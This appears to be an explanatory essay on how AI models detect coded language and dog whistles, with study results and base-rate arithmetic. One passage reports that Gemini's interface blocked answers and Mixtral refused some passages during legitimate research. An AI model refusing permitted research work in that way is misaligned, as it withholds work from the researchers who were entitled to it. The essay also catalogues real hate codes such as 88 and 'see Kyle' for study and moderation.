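# Calibration when a model is asked to detect coded or hidden meanings

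## Coded meanings, deniability and calibration

A dog whistle is an expression with an ordinary meaning for most people and a second meaning, often hostile, for a narrower audience. The name comes from the whistle that dogs can hear and humans cannot. Saul (2018), in *Dogwhistles, Political Manipulation, and Philosophy of Language*, traces the political term to Richard Morin of the Washington Post, who wrote in 1988 that survey respondents sometimes heard something in a question that the researchers did not. Number codes, emojis and images now serve the same purpose as phrases in campaign speeches, and people who see a suspicious one can ask an AI model what it means. The model must then judge whether there is a hidden message and how sure to sound. A well-calibrated model's stated probabilities match outcomes, so about 70% of the claims to which it gives a 70% probability are true.

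The number 88 shows why coded meanings are hard to detect. White supremacists and neo-Nazis use it to stand for "Heil Hitler", because H is the eighth letter of the alphabet. Oxford University Press' *Dogwhistles* (2024) gives the example of someone on a dating app in a sweatshirt with "88" on it, which could be a graduation year or a Nazi salute. The wearer's age and the rest of the profile would help a model tell which is meant, but a model that sees only the sweatshirt has no basis for favouring either reading.

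Words can be just as ambiguous. When Senator Josh Hawley said in 2019 that it was time to end "the cosmopolitan experiment", many listeners would have thought he was criticising worldly, well-travelled people, while others recognised an attack on Jews. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues, 2023) opens with this speech. The word "soy" usually refers to the bean, but people occasionally use it to mock liberal men as weak and effeminate.

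### What counts as a dog whistle

In *The definition and typological model of a dogwhistle*, Witten requires a dog whistle to have at least two plausible interpretations, one of them coded for a select audience and concealed so that outsiders do not know it exists. The interpretations must also differ substantially, so "I am going to the store" is not a dog whistle just because one listener thinks of a grocery store and another of a pet shop.

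A code of this kind need not be hostile. Some American hospitals page "Dr. Strong" to summon security to a combative patient, and gay speakers have used "friend of Dorothy" to identify themselves safely to one another. In *Dog Whistles, Covertly Coded Speech, and the Practices that Enable Them*, Quaranto groups these cases with the racist ones and says that in all of them only part of the audience receives the coded message, the rest do not notice that there is a code, and the effect recurs across speakers and occasions.

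Those features distinguish dog whistles from several similar kinds of language. Pig Latin keeps outsiders from understanding, but they can tell that they are missing something. The same is true of most in-group slang and jargon, since a listener who doesn't know the word "supererogatory" can tell that it is unfamiliar. Jargon made from everyday words is harder to notice, and people who know only the ordinary sense of "valid" can miss that a philosopher is using it differently. A private hint between friends may be perfectly hidden, but it works once and nobody else can reuse it. A euphemism softens a subject that the speaker expects everyone to recognise.

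Spellings designed to evade filters hide words from software but leave them readable to people, as with "coc@!ne", an example from *Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026). But some codes meant to evade moderation also hide the meaning from outsiders. Anti-vaccination groups have used carrot, cake and pizza emojis for vaccines to get past moderators, and a reader outside those groups sees only food. *Beyond Surface Forms* sorts expressions by how they hide a meaning, regardless of why, so its category includes drug slang, self-censorship and in-group signals. That is sensible for the paper's purpose, but doing well on so broad a category doesn't show that a detector can recognise a dog whistle.

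Saul also distinguishes overt dog whistles from covert ones. The target audience of an overt dog whistle knows that it is receiving a message. When George W. Bush said "wonder-working power" in 2003, for example, fundamentalist Christians knew the phrase as a reference to the power of Christ. A covert dog whistle works on people who do not notice it. One experiment that Saul describes asked people whether to spend money on prisons for "violent criminals" or on antipoverty programmes, and put the words "inner city" before "criminals" for half of them. People's racial attitudes strongly influenced their answers when the question included those words, but had no relationship to their answers when it did not. A model may have no secret message to decode in a covert dog whistle, because the phrase works by leading people to apply an existing attitude to a new subject.

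### How deniability works

Deniability is the speaker's ability to point to the ordinary meaning when someone accuses them of the hidden one. A standard example is a driver who has run a red light. If she tells the police officer "I will give you money if you let me go without a ticket", she cannot plausibly deny offering a bribe. If she asks whether they can take care of the ticket on the spot, she can later say that she meant paying the fine by card. Fus-Holmedal (2025) explains in *Linguistic Plausible Deniability* that she redirects attention to a nearby context in which the innocent reading would have been natural. Deniability comes in degrees, and the story about the card is not very convincing. Deniability also protects the audience, since a voter can agree with a coded remark about crime without having to think of himself, or let others think of him, as a racist.

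Philosophers and linguists disagree about where the innocent reading comes from. Quaranto traces it to two linguistic practices, one that every competent speaker shares and one that only some people know. Both must be usable in the same setting. "States' rights" has a long history as a racist code, for example, but the coded practice may not be available among constitutional lawyers discussing the Tenth Amendment and mask mandates. The linguists Robert Henderson and Elin McCready instead emphasize the speaker's persona, meaning the kind of person who talks this way. Insiders combine the persona with the literal content to arrive at the coded meaning, while outsiders get only the literal content.

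Khoo (2017), in *Code words in political discourse*, uses linguistic tests to argue that terms such as "inner city" do not contain a hidden meaning. "Funny" is ambiguous, so "a funny man who is not humorous" makes sense. If "inner city" could likewise mean "poor and African American", then "an inner city pastor who lives and works in the suburbs" should make sense too, but it sounds contradictory. Nor does race seem to be a background part of the meaning. "John stopped smoking; he never smoked" contradicts itself, whereas "inner city families, most of whom are white" does not. Khoo concludes that hearers supply the racial content themselves. When a politician says that a programme will help inner city families, a listener who already believes that such families are mostly poor and Black infers that it will mostly help poor Black families. The politician can then deny having said anything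 about race, and the denial is accurate as a report of his words.

These tests may not rule out looser kinds of ambiguity between related meanings. The account also fits "inner city" far better than 88, because readers can't get from 88 to Hitler through general beliefs about numbers and must have learned the code. A model can look up 88 in a glossary, but to judge "inner city" it needs some idea of what a particular audience already believes.

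### Dog whistles without intent

People often repeat a coded expression without knowing it is coded. Saul counts this as an unintentional dog whistle if it "has the same effect as an intentional dogwhistle". Her main example is the 1988 Willie Horton advertisement, which attacked the presidential candidate Michael Dukakis over a prison furlough scheme by showing the face of a Black man who had committed violent crimes while on furlough. The advertisement ran briefly in a small area. Reporters then spread its racial appeal nationwide, many of them unintentionally, by showing it repeatedly in stories about crime and negative campaigning.

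Witten defines a dog whistler as someone who intends, perhaps subconsciously, to convey the coded message and is "not simply a repeater or otherwise accidental deliverer of one", which would exclude those reporters. Quaranto holds that dog whistling does not require intention, and that intention is not always enough. For example, a speaker who intends "states' rights" as a coded message does not send one if his listeners know only British English.

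Saul and Witten disagree largely about what to call a dog whistle, and could do so even if they agreed on every fact about the reporters. Their definitions still matter when someone asks a model "is this a dog whistle?", because a yes describes the effect of the words under Saul's definition but accuses the speaker under Witten's. Witten also allows for subconscious intent, which makes the accusation hard to rebut, since almost any repetition of "inner city" might reflect a bias the speaker is unaware of.

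### Three claims in one question

It is better to take the question apart. Someone who says that a post contains a dog whistle may be making any or all of these claims:

- Existence: some community uses the expression with a coded meaning.
- Use: that meaning is in play in this particular post.
- Intention: the person who wrote the post meant it to be.

Evidence that a code exists comes from glossaries, histories and the testimony of insiders. Mendelsohn and colleagues compiled a glossary of 340 English-language dog whistles, each with a sourced explanation and at least one real example. Although an entry is good evidence that a code exists, it is poor evidence that any given sentence uses it. In *Silent Signals, Loud Impact*, Kruk, Marchini and colleagues (2024) searched Reddit and US congressional records for the glossary's terms and found about 7.1 million matching passages, which they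 could not yet sort into coded and innocent uses. Some terms are also unavoidable. George Soros's name is a widespread antisemitic dog whistle, but anyone discussing what he has actually done has to use it.

Using a coded message does not establish that someone intended its hidden meaning either. In 2012 the British politician Jeremy Corbyn voiced support online for an artist whose mural was facing removal. The mural showed hook-nosed bankers, a classic antisemitic image. Saul, writing for Oxford University Press, at first agreed with those who thought that Corbyn could not have missed the antisemitism. Then she found that very many of her friends in Britain did not see it and were sceptical when she pointed it out. Learning how common this was left her unsure whether Corbyn had seen it.

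Intention can also be present when the other two are missing. In one of Quaranto's invented examples, a speaker has heard that "welfare" works as a racist code but misremembers and says "Social Security" instead. He intends a dog whistle, but no community uses that phrase as one.

Witten writes that intent cannot be proven. She goes too far when she infers that, because the speaker can always deny it, nobody can empirically prove that a dog whistle exists. A denial is one piece of evidence among others, and she notes herself that surrounding images and context can weaken it. Austrian Nazis mark Hitler's birthday by posting pictures of egg dumplings, his favourite dish, and a policeman there received a prison sentence for taking part, so a court evidently accepted that the pictures had a coded meaning. Such findings are rare, though. Calibration compares stated probabilities with outcomes,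 but most claims about what a stranger meant are never settled, so they have no outcome to compare.

Judging by words alone also leads to errors with referential uses, in which a writer mentions a code to quote, report, explain or criticise it, not to signal its hidden meaning. Mendelsohn and colleagues found that the members of Congress who said the name "Willie Horton" in 1988 were extremely conservative on average, but that the average soon moved in a liberal direction, presumably because critics of the advertisement had started using the name. A keyword count would not distinguish the two groups. A model that flags a critic for quoting a slogan has mistaken referential use for signalling. Referential use can still do harm, though, since the reporters who replayed the advertisement were in a sense only reporting on it.

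### Counting the mistakes

Suppose that a detector examines 1,000 posts containing "88", and that 50 of them are coded. The figures are invented.

| | Coded | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Suppose a detector screens 1,000 posts, 50 of which are coded. The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of all posts that are coded, here 5%. Recall is the share of coded posts that the detector flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of innocent posts that it wrongly flags, here 95 of 950, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are coded, here 40 of 135, or about 30%. The detector is therefore wrong about most of the posts it flags, even though it catches most coded posts and wrongly flags few innocent ones. Bayes' rule shows that this happens because the base rate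 is low.

If the detector gave each of its 135 flags a 90% probability of being coded, it would be overconfident, because about 121 of them should then be coded and only 40 are. A probability of 30% would have been calibrated. But calibration alone doesn't make a detector useful. One that gave every post in the table a 5% probability would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone decide which posts to look at.

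Some false positives come from apophenia, the tendency to see meaningful patterns in unrelated or random material. For example, a model may treat an 88 in a price or a bus number as coded because 88 is also a real code. Researchers can count missed posts only for codes they know about, so a recall of 80% normally means that the model found 80% of the posts that use known codes. Mendelsohn and colleagues point out that people outside the in-group may not know that a dog whistle exists at all.

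When a detector misses a coded post, it harms the people the post attacks, who keep encountering it while its author can still deny the meaning. Mendelsohn and colleagues found that a widely used commercial toxicity filter rated hateful messages as far less toxic when a term such as "cosmopolitan" replaced the plain name of the group. Flagging an innocent post harms its author, who might be the graduate of 1988, a critic quoting a slogan, or someone repeating a phrase from the news. These people have trouble defending themselves because their truthful answer, "I only meant the ordinary thing," is also what a dog whistler would say.

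## What language models can recognise

How often a model makes either mistake depends on how much information the question supplies. Someone who asks what 88 means to neo-Nazis has named both the code and the community. Someone who asks whether the 88 on a particular sweatshirt is coded has still named the term, but not the community. A person who pastes in a whole post and asks if it contains a dog whistle leaves the model to find the term, and a moderator who asks what codes a forum has invented this month can't tell the model what to look for. Researchers have tested models on all of these tasks, and the models do far better with documented codes than with new ones.

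### Defining a known code

In 2023 Mendelsohn and colleagues tested GPT-3, an OpenAI model now several generations old, on the 340 terms in their glossary. Counting variants, such as an emoji and its description in words, they tested 480 expressions, each with 12 prompts. Most of the prompts began with a definition of a dog whistle, and half contained the word "secretly", as in "'cosmopolitan' secretly means". GPT-3 gave the covert meaning in 8.5% of its answers when the prompt had neither the definition nor "secretly", 29.6% with "secretly" alone, 43.7% with a definition alone and 54.3% with both.

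At least one prompt produced the right meaning for 80.3% of the dog whistles. GPT-3 had evidently learned most of these codes in training, but it rarely gave the coded meaning when asked a plain question. An innocent explanation from a model like this is therefore weak evidence that a phrase has no coded meaning. The results also don't show how often asking what a word "secretly" means would lead GPT-3 to invent a coded meaning for an ordinary word, because every expression in the test was a real code.

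GPT-3 was also right more often about the language of mainstream politics (56.0% of answers) than about codes from the internet (29.4%). It was worst at transphobic codes. Mendelsohn and colleagues suggest that many of these are recent, and that they are often emojis in screen names and profiles rather than words in posts.

The vocabulary of extremist forums is harder still for models to recognise. *IYKYK* (De Kock, Talat and colleagues, 2025) studied two of these forums, the misogynist Incels and the white supremacist Stormfront. Much of their vocabulary is in-group slang rather than dog whistles. One post used "roping" for suicide and "going ER" for mass murder of women, after the killer Elliot Rodger. Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, translated the post as being about romantic relationships and emotional distress.

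Human experts then graded 2,400 of the model's definitions. When the prompt contained only the word and a general description of in-group language, Llama 3.3 correctly defined 44.7% of the Incels terms. With fuller instructions and ten posts that used the word, it correctly defined 90.3% of them. With the same kind of prompt, it correctly defined 73.5% of the Stormfront terms, perhaps because Stormfront members rely more on acronyms and symbols. For example, "KLASP" stands for "Klannish Loyalty a Sacred Principle", which no reader could work out from the surrounding sentence. Example posts can also mislead the model. "Apache" refers to a transphobic meme, but all ten sample posts happened to be about real helicopters.

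### Telling coded from innocent uses

A model that can define "soy" as an insult may still not recognise whether a particular sentence uses it as an insult or refers to soy milk. To test this, Kruk and colleagues gave models a term, its coded meaning and about ten sentences containing the term, and asked which sentences used the coded meaning. The test had 124 sentences and 13 terms. The answers varied from run to run, so they asked each question up to five times and kept only the verdicts that never changed. With this filter, GPT-4's precision reached 96.2%.

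The filter lowered recall because it discards every sentence on which the model gives inconsistent answers. That suits researchers who are building a dataset and can do without the hard cases. It is less useful to someone who wants an answer about one particular post, which may well be a hard case.

Kruk and colleagues then ran GPT-4 three times over 100,000 of the passages they had collected by keyword and kept 16,550 as coded. When they checked 400 of these by hand, precision was 85.3%, well below the level in the test. It rose to 89.4% when they also accepted passages where the term was coded but its hidden meaning differed from the glossary's. Most of the remaining errors involved referential or unintentional uses. For example, GPT-4 counted Representative Cynthia McKinney's use of "terrorist" as an Islamophobic dog whistle in a 2001 speech warning Congress that Muslims abroad feared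 a war against Islam. Running the model again does little to catch such an error, since a model that mistakes criticism for signalling may do so every time.

Some models gave no answer for certain passages. Google's interface blocked Gemini's answers about some passages containing "terrorists" or "groomers", even after the researchers turned off its adjustable safety filters, and the open model Mixtral refused to respond to some containing "fatherless".

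Reclaimed slurs raise a similar difficulty, although their meaning is not hidden. The same word can express pride when members of a group use it and contempt when outsiders do. Because Google is retiring Perspective API, the toxicity filter that Mendelsohn and colleagues found easy to fool with dog whistles, platforms are increasingly leaving such decisions to language models that read a written policy. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), an audit of moderation systems, found that none reliably agreed with the judgement of the communities concerned, and that all did worst on words reclaimed by Black speakers. Adding explicit definitions to the prompt changed the models' justifications more than their decisions. Even with a list of a word's possible meanings, a model still has to work out who is speaking and to whom.

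### Spotting a code in an unmarked sentence

Kruk and colleagues also tested models without telling them which term to look at. They used 100 sentences. Half contained a dog whistle, a quarter contained an innocent use of a dog whistle term and a quarter contained no such term. The model had to decide whether a dog whistle was present, pick it out and define it. For comparison, 62 crowdworkers answered the same questions, choosing terms and definitions from a list of options. These are the accuracy scores when the prompt contained no worked examples:

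| | Is one present? | Which expression? | What does it mean? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 66.8% | 49.0% | 47.3% |
| Mixtral | 68.0% | 59.0% | 58.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 80.0% | 58.0% | 52.0% |
| Gemini | 81.0% | 69.7% | 66.7% |
| GPT-4 | 85.0% | 59.8% | 54.6% |

GPT-4 was the best at detecting whether a dog whistle was present, but its accuracy fell by 25 points when it had to identify the expression. Models often correctly detected that a sentence contained a dog whistle but picked out a different provocative phrase. Mendelsohn and colleagues had found the same problem in a small trial with GPT-4. One of their examples was "did you see Kyle?", which white supremacists use because "see Kyle" sounds like "Sieg Heil". GPT-4 correctly connected the message with white supremacy, but it missed the pun and gave a false explanation. A user who sees only a "yes" can't tell whether the model identified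 the dog whistle or was right by luck, and so should trust the answer less than an accuracy of 85% would suggest.

Worked examples in the prompt helped, raising Gemini's scores to 86.7%, 75.5% and 73.5%. The models also beat the crowdworkers throughout, but the crowdworkers were members of the general public, who are not meant to notice dog whistles. Kruk and colleagues did not compare the models with experts.

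De Kock and colleagues did use expert judgements. They gave seven models 3,050 candidate words from each forum and asked whether each word was in-group language. Llama 3.3 did best, with an F-score of 80.0% for Incels and 64.4% for Stormfront. An F-score combines precision and recall, and is high only when both are high. The Incels vocabulary was easier partly because the forum's members build many words from the same pieces, such as "-cel" and "-maxx". Without those words, the best score for Incels was 71.0%.

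Sample posts had helped a lot with definitions, but here they raised recall and lowered precision for most models, which recognised more of the in-group words but also wrongly accepted more ordinary ones. De Kock and colleagues think this may be because the prompt said which forum the posts came from. If so, the models were treating a suspicious source as evidence that a word was in-group language, even though people on extremist forums use mostly ordinary words.

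Firoozfar and colleagues ran a more recent test, with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4. They collected 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky between October 2025 and May 2026, and 44.8% of these contained coded language in their broad sense, which includes drug slang and disguised spellings. They wanted to know whether it helps to describe the ways in which people hide meanings. Wei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cracking the Code*, had already found that it did for older open models and implicit hate speech, meaning hateful content without openly hateful words. Their prompts described six coding strategies, such as irony, puns and abbreviations. Firoozfar and colleagues' taxonomy has 11 main classes and 33 subclasses. The table shows how well each model found the exact coded expressions, with and without it:

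| | Recall without | Recall with | Precision without | Precision with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48.3% | 62.3% | 79.1% | 70.7% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 61.8% | 66.0% | 74.6% | 72.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 53.4% | 58.9% | 68.3% | 71.3% |

All three models found more of the coded expressions with the taxonomy, but GPT-5.4 also raised many more false alarms, and Sonnet 4.6 a few more. The best recall was 66.0%, so even that model missed about a third of the expressions. When the task was only to detect whether a post contained any coded language, the models' accuracy with the taxonomy was between 82.8% and 84.3%. However, GPT-5.4 did worse with two of the four older taxonomies tested than with no taxonomy.

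Recognition also varied by the type of coded expression. With the full taxonomy, GPT-5.4 recognised 95.2% of the posts that used a cipher or similar system, such as 161 for "Anti-Fascist Action", in which each digit gives a letter's place in the alphabet. A model can decode such an expression by applying a rule. But GPT-5.4 recognised only 71.1% of the posts in which a familiar word or sign, such as "soy", had taken on a new meaning within some group. This class had the lowest figure of the 11 and most resembles a dog whistle made from an everyday word.

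Results can also vary widely between languages. Chinese speakers sometimes hide complaints in their Google Maps reviews so that machine translation will not reveal them to the restaurant. "Newspaper eat" makes no sense in English, but the Chinese for it sounds like "not tasty" said quickly. Wan, Li and Huang (2026), in *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*, collected 7,744 reviews in Chinese, 900 of them coded, and asked five models to identify the coded ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the best balance, with a precision of 77% and a recall of 79%. Gemini 2.5 Flash found 92% of the coded reviews with a precision of 67%. About two thirds of the reviews flagged by a small Llama model were not coded.

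Firoozfar and colleagues tried their own prompts on 800 of these reviews, about half of them coded. Without a taxonomy, GPT-5.4 classified 58.3% of the reviews correctly, not much better than the 51% it would have scored by always answering no, and it found only 12.1% of the coded expressions. The taxonomy raised this to 36.0%, and Sonnet 4.6 reached 61.6%. GPT-5.4's poor result is surprising because smaller and older models had done well. The most likely explanation is the prompts, since Wan and colleagues included examples of Chinese codes in theirs and Firoozfar and colleagues did not adapt their taxonomy to Chinese. In any case, a score in English or from one carefully written prompt is weak evidence of how the same model will answer an ordinary user in another language.

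### Discovering new codes

The simplest way to look for unfamiliar codes is to ask a model to list some. When Mendelsohn and colleagues did this, GPT-3 produced 153 of the 340 dog whistles in their glossary, or 45%. It produced 69.4% of those from formal politics but only 12.9% of those from the internet, and the only symbol it produced was the triple parentheses that antisemites put around Jewish names. On average, about two thirds of its frequent suggestions were real dog whistles. The others included phrases such as "I'm not racist but...", which may accompany a dog whistle but isn't one. Such a list comes from the model's training data, so it can help a researcher who has overlooked a code but is unlikely to include a very recent one.

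*Making FETCH! Happen* (Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues, 2024) sets a task closer to real discovery. A system receives a large collection of posts and a fifth of the known dog whistles that occur in it, and has to find the rest. The researchers used three collections: the Reddit posts that GPT-4 had identified as coded in Kruk and colleagues' work, about 300,000 posts from the far-right network Gab, and 7 million tweets, most of which contain no known dog whistle.

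Earlier methods looked for words that appear in similar contexts to known dog whistles. Their F-scores, weighted towards precision, were below 5% almost everywhere, and the best was 5.9% on Reddit. Sasse and colleagues' system, EarShot, first finds the posts most similar in meaning to those that contain a known dog whistle. In one version, a language model then lists any dog whistles in them. In another, a classifier or language model discards the posts that look harmless, and a program extracts keywords from the rest. EarShot's best F-scores were 23.3% on Reddit, 5.7% on Gab and 4.6% on Twitter.

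On Twitter, the version that relied on a language model to list the codes found 60.3% of them, but its precision was only 0.94%, so a moderator would have to read more than 100 suggestions to find a correct one. The keyword version had a precision of about 10% but found only 1.5% of the codes. None of the systems found emoji codes such as the "OK" hand sign. They also missed terms with many ordinary uses, such as "Federal Reserve", and recent ones such as "jogger", a racist code that appeared in 2020 after the killing of Ahmaud Arbery, a Black man who was out running.

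These scores may be too low. The answer key was Mendelsohn and colleagues' glossary, or the part of it that Kruk and colleagues had found in use, so any new dog whistle a system discovered would have counted as an error. The language models were also small open models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, and a larger model might well do better. Even allowing for both limitations, a precision below 1% is very low.

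Newer models can also be unreliable because their answers change when the same question is repeated. In *HALTT*, Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026) looked for everyday words that had turned into insults. They gave two versions of Google's Gemini 3 a list of 522 words and asked which were hateful by the standards of the early twentieth century and, separately, which were hateful by today's. Words with different answers were candidates. When they repeated this ten times with the same model, the candidate lists overlapped by only about 20% on average, and single lists from the two versions overlapped by about 5%. The researchers therefore pooled each version's ten lists and kept the 23 words that appeared in both pools, four of which they later rejected. Someone who asks only once cannot tell from the list they get how different the next would be.

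### Why word lists and training data go out of date

A dog whistle works only while outsiders don't notice it, so exposing one gives its users a reason to replace it. Willie Horton's name stopped working as a racist code soon after critics explained how the 1988 advertisement used it. Popularity can also weaken a code, as Wan and colleagues observe that funny or easily recognised codes spread furthest and hide their meaning less well as they spread. Of the 184 coded expressions in their reviews, 111 appeared only once.

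Mendelsohn and colleagues call their glossary an attempt to document "a moving target". By the time someone has noticed a code, found a source for it and written the entry, the people who invented it may have stopped using it. Terms can also stay in use while their hidden meaning changes. In the glossary, "terrorist" is a code for Muslims, but Kruk and colleagues found Reddit users applying it to liberals who support gay and transgender rights.

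Classifiers trained on labelled posts also go out of date. Franzese and colleagues cite earlier work in which hate speech classifiers lost more than 10 to 15% of their F-score on posts written well outside the period of their training data. Large language models learn from far more text, but that text also stops at some date. Mendelsohn and colleagues suspect that GPT-3 may have learned some dog whistles from articles that exposed them. If this is generally true, models will be best at recognising notorious codes, which careful speakers have most reason to avoid. Developers also commonly remove toxic text from training data, and de Kock and colleagues point out that this removes examples of how extremists write.

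Training data can mislead a model about the past too. Franzese and colleagues warn that models tend to treat currently offensive words as if they had always been offensive. For one step of their work, they showed the model only dictionary definitions, without the words, so that it could not rely on a word's present reputation. A model with this bias could miss a six-month-old code and also read an insult into a newspaper from 1905.

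Fresh examples can make up for some of this, as the sample posts did when Llama 3.3 defined Incels slang. De Kock and colleagues also trained a smaller model further on millions of posts from the two forums, and its F-score at judging how radical an English text was rose from 56.9% to as much as 62.1%. But to collect the right posts, someone must already suspect a particular community or word. A user who pastes a single sentence into a chatbot usually suspects neither, and if the code is newer than the model's training data, the model may be able to give only the ordinary meaning.

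## Base rates and the strength of a clue

About half of the texts in the detection tests of Kruk and colleagues and of Firoozfar and colleagues were coded. Coded posts are far rarer in most places where people would use a detector, so it will be wrong about a much larger share of the posts it flags there, even if its recall and false positive rate stay the same. A test score therefore means little for a platform until someone has estimated the base rate there.

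### Why precision falls when codes are rare

A collection of N posts with prevalence p contains pN coded posts, and a detector with recall r flags rpN of them. The other (1 − p)N posts are innocent, and a detector with false positive rate f flags f(1 − p)N of those. Dividing the coded flags by all the flags gives:

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

Take an invented detector with a recall of 87% and a false positive rate of 15%. These are its results on 100,000 posts:

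| Prevalence | Coded posts flagged | Innocent posts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 43,500 | 7,500 | 85% |
| 10% | 8,700 | 13,500 | 39% |
| 1% | 870 | 14,850 | 5.5% |
| 0.1% | 87 | 14,985 | 0.6% |

The detector is equally good in every row, but as coded posts become rarer, its false positives far outnumber the coded posts it catches. Better recall hardly helps. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the detector would have a precision of only 0.7% even if it caught every coded post. For half of its flags to be correct at that prevalence, it would need a false positive rate of about 0.09%, or fewer than one in 1,000 innocent posts flagged.

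Very small error rates can therefore be misleading. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the content posted on Facebook and Instagram in one quarter of 2025. But if 0.1% of the content broke the rules and Meta removed all of it, removing another 0.1% by mistake would make half of the removals wrong. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives a more useful figure, an average precision of about 91% on Facebook. That average covers every kind of violation, so precision on coded hate could be much lower.

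Hate speech detectors lose precision when they are used on ordinary social media posts. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested public detectors on three kinds of material and scored them by average precision, which is roughly precision averaged over all levels of recall. The detectors averaged 87.2% on short test sentences designed around known difficulties, 40% on earlier academic datasets and 9.4% on a random sample of tweets. The scores fell partly because hate speech is rare, but also because the detectors often confused it with offensive tweets that were not hateful, such as ordinary insults. These were between 2.5 and 19 times as common as hate speech, depending on the language or country.

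Sasse and colleagues' search for unknown dog whistles shows a similar drop in precision with a single language model. The version that had a precision of under 1% on Twitter reached 14.6% on the Reddit collection, where every post was supposed to contain a code, although its recall was lower there, at 46.6%. The Twitter collection was also several hundred times larger, which gave the model more chances to make wrong suggestions. It still had a higher share of possible codes than the real Twitter, because the researchers made sure that one tweet in seven contained a known dog whistle term.

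Prevalence also affects comparisons between test sets. De Kock and colleagues' experts accepted 46% of the candidate words from Incels as in-group language, but only 13% of those from Stormfront. With the same recall and false positive rate on both lists, the invented detector would have an F-score of 85% for Incels and 61% for Stormfront. Llama 3.3's lower score for Stormfront therefore does not by itself show that the model was worse at identifying Stormfront's in-group language.

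### How common hateful posts are

The available estimates of prevalence are for hateful posts in general, not coded ones. The most careful come from *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), which used a dataset of all 375 million public tweets from a 24-hour period in September 2022. Trained native speakers labeled a large sample of these tweets. An estimated 0.29% of tweets in eight languages were hateful, and 0.025% were violently hateful. At a prevalence of 0.29%, the invented detector would have a precision of 1.7%.

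*HateDay* used tweets from the same day but found an average of 0.7%. Much of the difference probably comes from definitions. The 2026 study applied Twitter's own policy on hateful conduct, whereas *HateDay* also counted attacks on political groups, such as "Greens are vermin", which made up 66% of the hate in German. Coded hate could be more common than either figure, since annotators who do not know a code will label the post as harmless.

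Tonneau and colleagues also tried GPT-5.1, which is no longer OpenAI's best model, and it reached high recall only at very low precision. Older detectors that give each tweet a score were useful for ranking, as the top-scoring 3.2% of tweets included about half of the hateful ones. Roughly one tweet in 22 in that group was hateful, compared with one in 345 overall. Such a ranking saves a moderator a lot of reading, but it doesn't justify telling someone who wrote one of those tweets that it is hateful.

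Meta's prevalence figures count views, so a post that a million people see counts far more than one that ten people see. Culliford's *Facebook estimates hate speech seen in 1 out of 1000 views* reports that Facebook's first estimate for hate speech, published in 2020, was 10 to 11 of every 10,000 views. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* reports Meta's statement that the prevalence of hate speech remained stable throughout 2025. But Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (2025) notes that Meta had rewritten its rules early that year to allow some posts targeting immigrants and LGBTQ people. Under the looser rules, hostile posts could have become more common even if the rate of rule-breaking stayed the same.

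Changes in labelling can alter the figures too. The measured prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025, and Meta attributes the rise to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work.

Counts of removed posts are an even worse guide to base rates. Facebook acted on 5.8 million hateful items in the last quarter of 2024 and 1.2 million in the third quarter of 2025, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content*. Between those quarters, Meta largely stopped searching for such posts itself and began relying on user reports.

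### The strength of a clue

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. The likelihood ratio of a clue is how many times more often it appears in coded cases than in innocent ones. The rule is then a single multiplication:

odds after the clue = odds before the clue × likelihood ratio

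A flag from the invented detector has a likelihood ratio of 87/15, or 5.8. At a prevalence of 1%, it raises the odds from 1:99 to 5.8:99, which is a probability of 5.5%, as in the table.

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 accounts is coded, meaning that its owner uses it to signal neo-Nazi beliefs, and that "88" appears in the usernames of 4% of coded accounts and 0.2% of the rest. These numbers are invented. The likelihood ratio is 20, so an "88" raises the odds that an account is coded from 1 to 999 to 20 to 999, a probability of about 2%. Counting accounts gives the same answer. In a million accounts, 40 of the 1,000 coded ones and 1,998 of the 999,000 others have an "88", so only 40 of the 2,038 accounts with an "88" are coded.

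Here, an 88 makes the coded reading about 20 times as likely. That is a strong clue, but the reading is still improbable because neo-Nazis are rare. A model that calls the owner a probable neo-Nazi has recognised the code but not accounted for this base rate.

Suppose the account also posts a picture of egg dumplings on 20 April, Hitler's birthday, and that coded accounts do this 50 times as often as innocent ones. If the dumplings and the 88 are independent clues, the odds become 1,000 to 999, a probability of about 50%.

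Independence here means that coded accounts with an 88 are no more likely to post the dumplings than other coded accounts are, and that the same is true among innocent accounts. Many pairs of clues are not independent. Suppose the second clue, instead of the dumplings, is an 88 in the owner's email address. It might also have a likelihood ratio of 20 on its own, and treating the two clues as independent would give odds of 400 to 999, or a probability of 29%. But people tend to reuse a username whatever their reason for choosing it. If 80% of the coded owners with an 88 in their username also have one in their address, and so do 80% of the innocent ones, then the address provides no further evidence and the probability is still 2%. The strength of a new clue therefore depends on how well it separates coded from innocent cases among those that already show the earlier clue.

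Dependence can also make an otherwise irrelevant fact matter. A birth year of 1988 is almost no evidence of whether someone is a neo-Nazi, but it is an ordinary explanation for an 88. If 50% of the owners who use 88 innocently were born in 1988, compared with 5% of those who use it as code, the likelihood ratio is 0.1, and the probability of a coded meaning falls from 2% to 0.2%.

A model can easily count the same evidence twice when it reads a post. An angry tone, a flag and the word "border" may all appear because the post is about immigration. If the model treats them as separate signs of a code, its answer will be overconfident. Someone who checks many accounts for many possible clues will also find some matches by chance.

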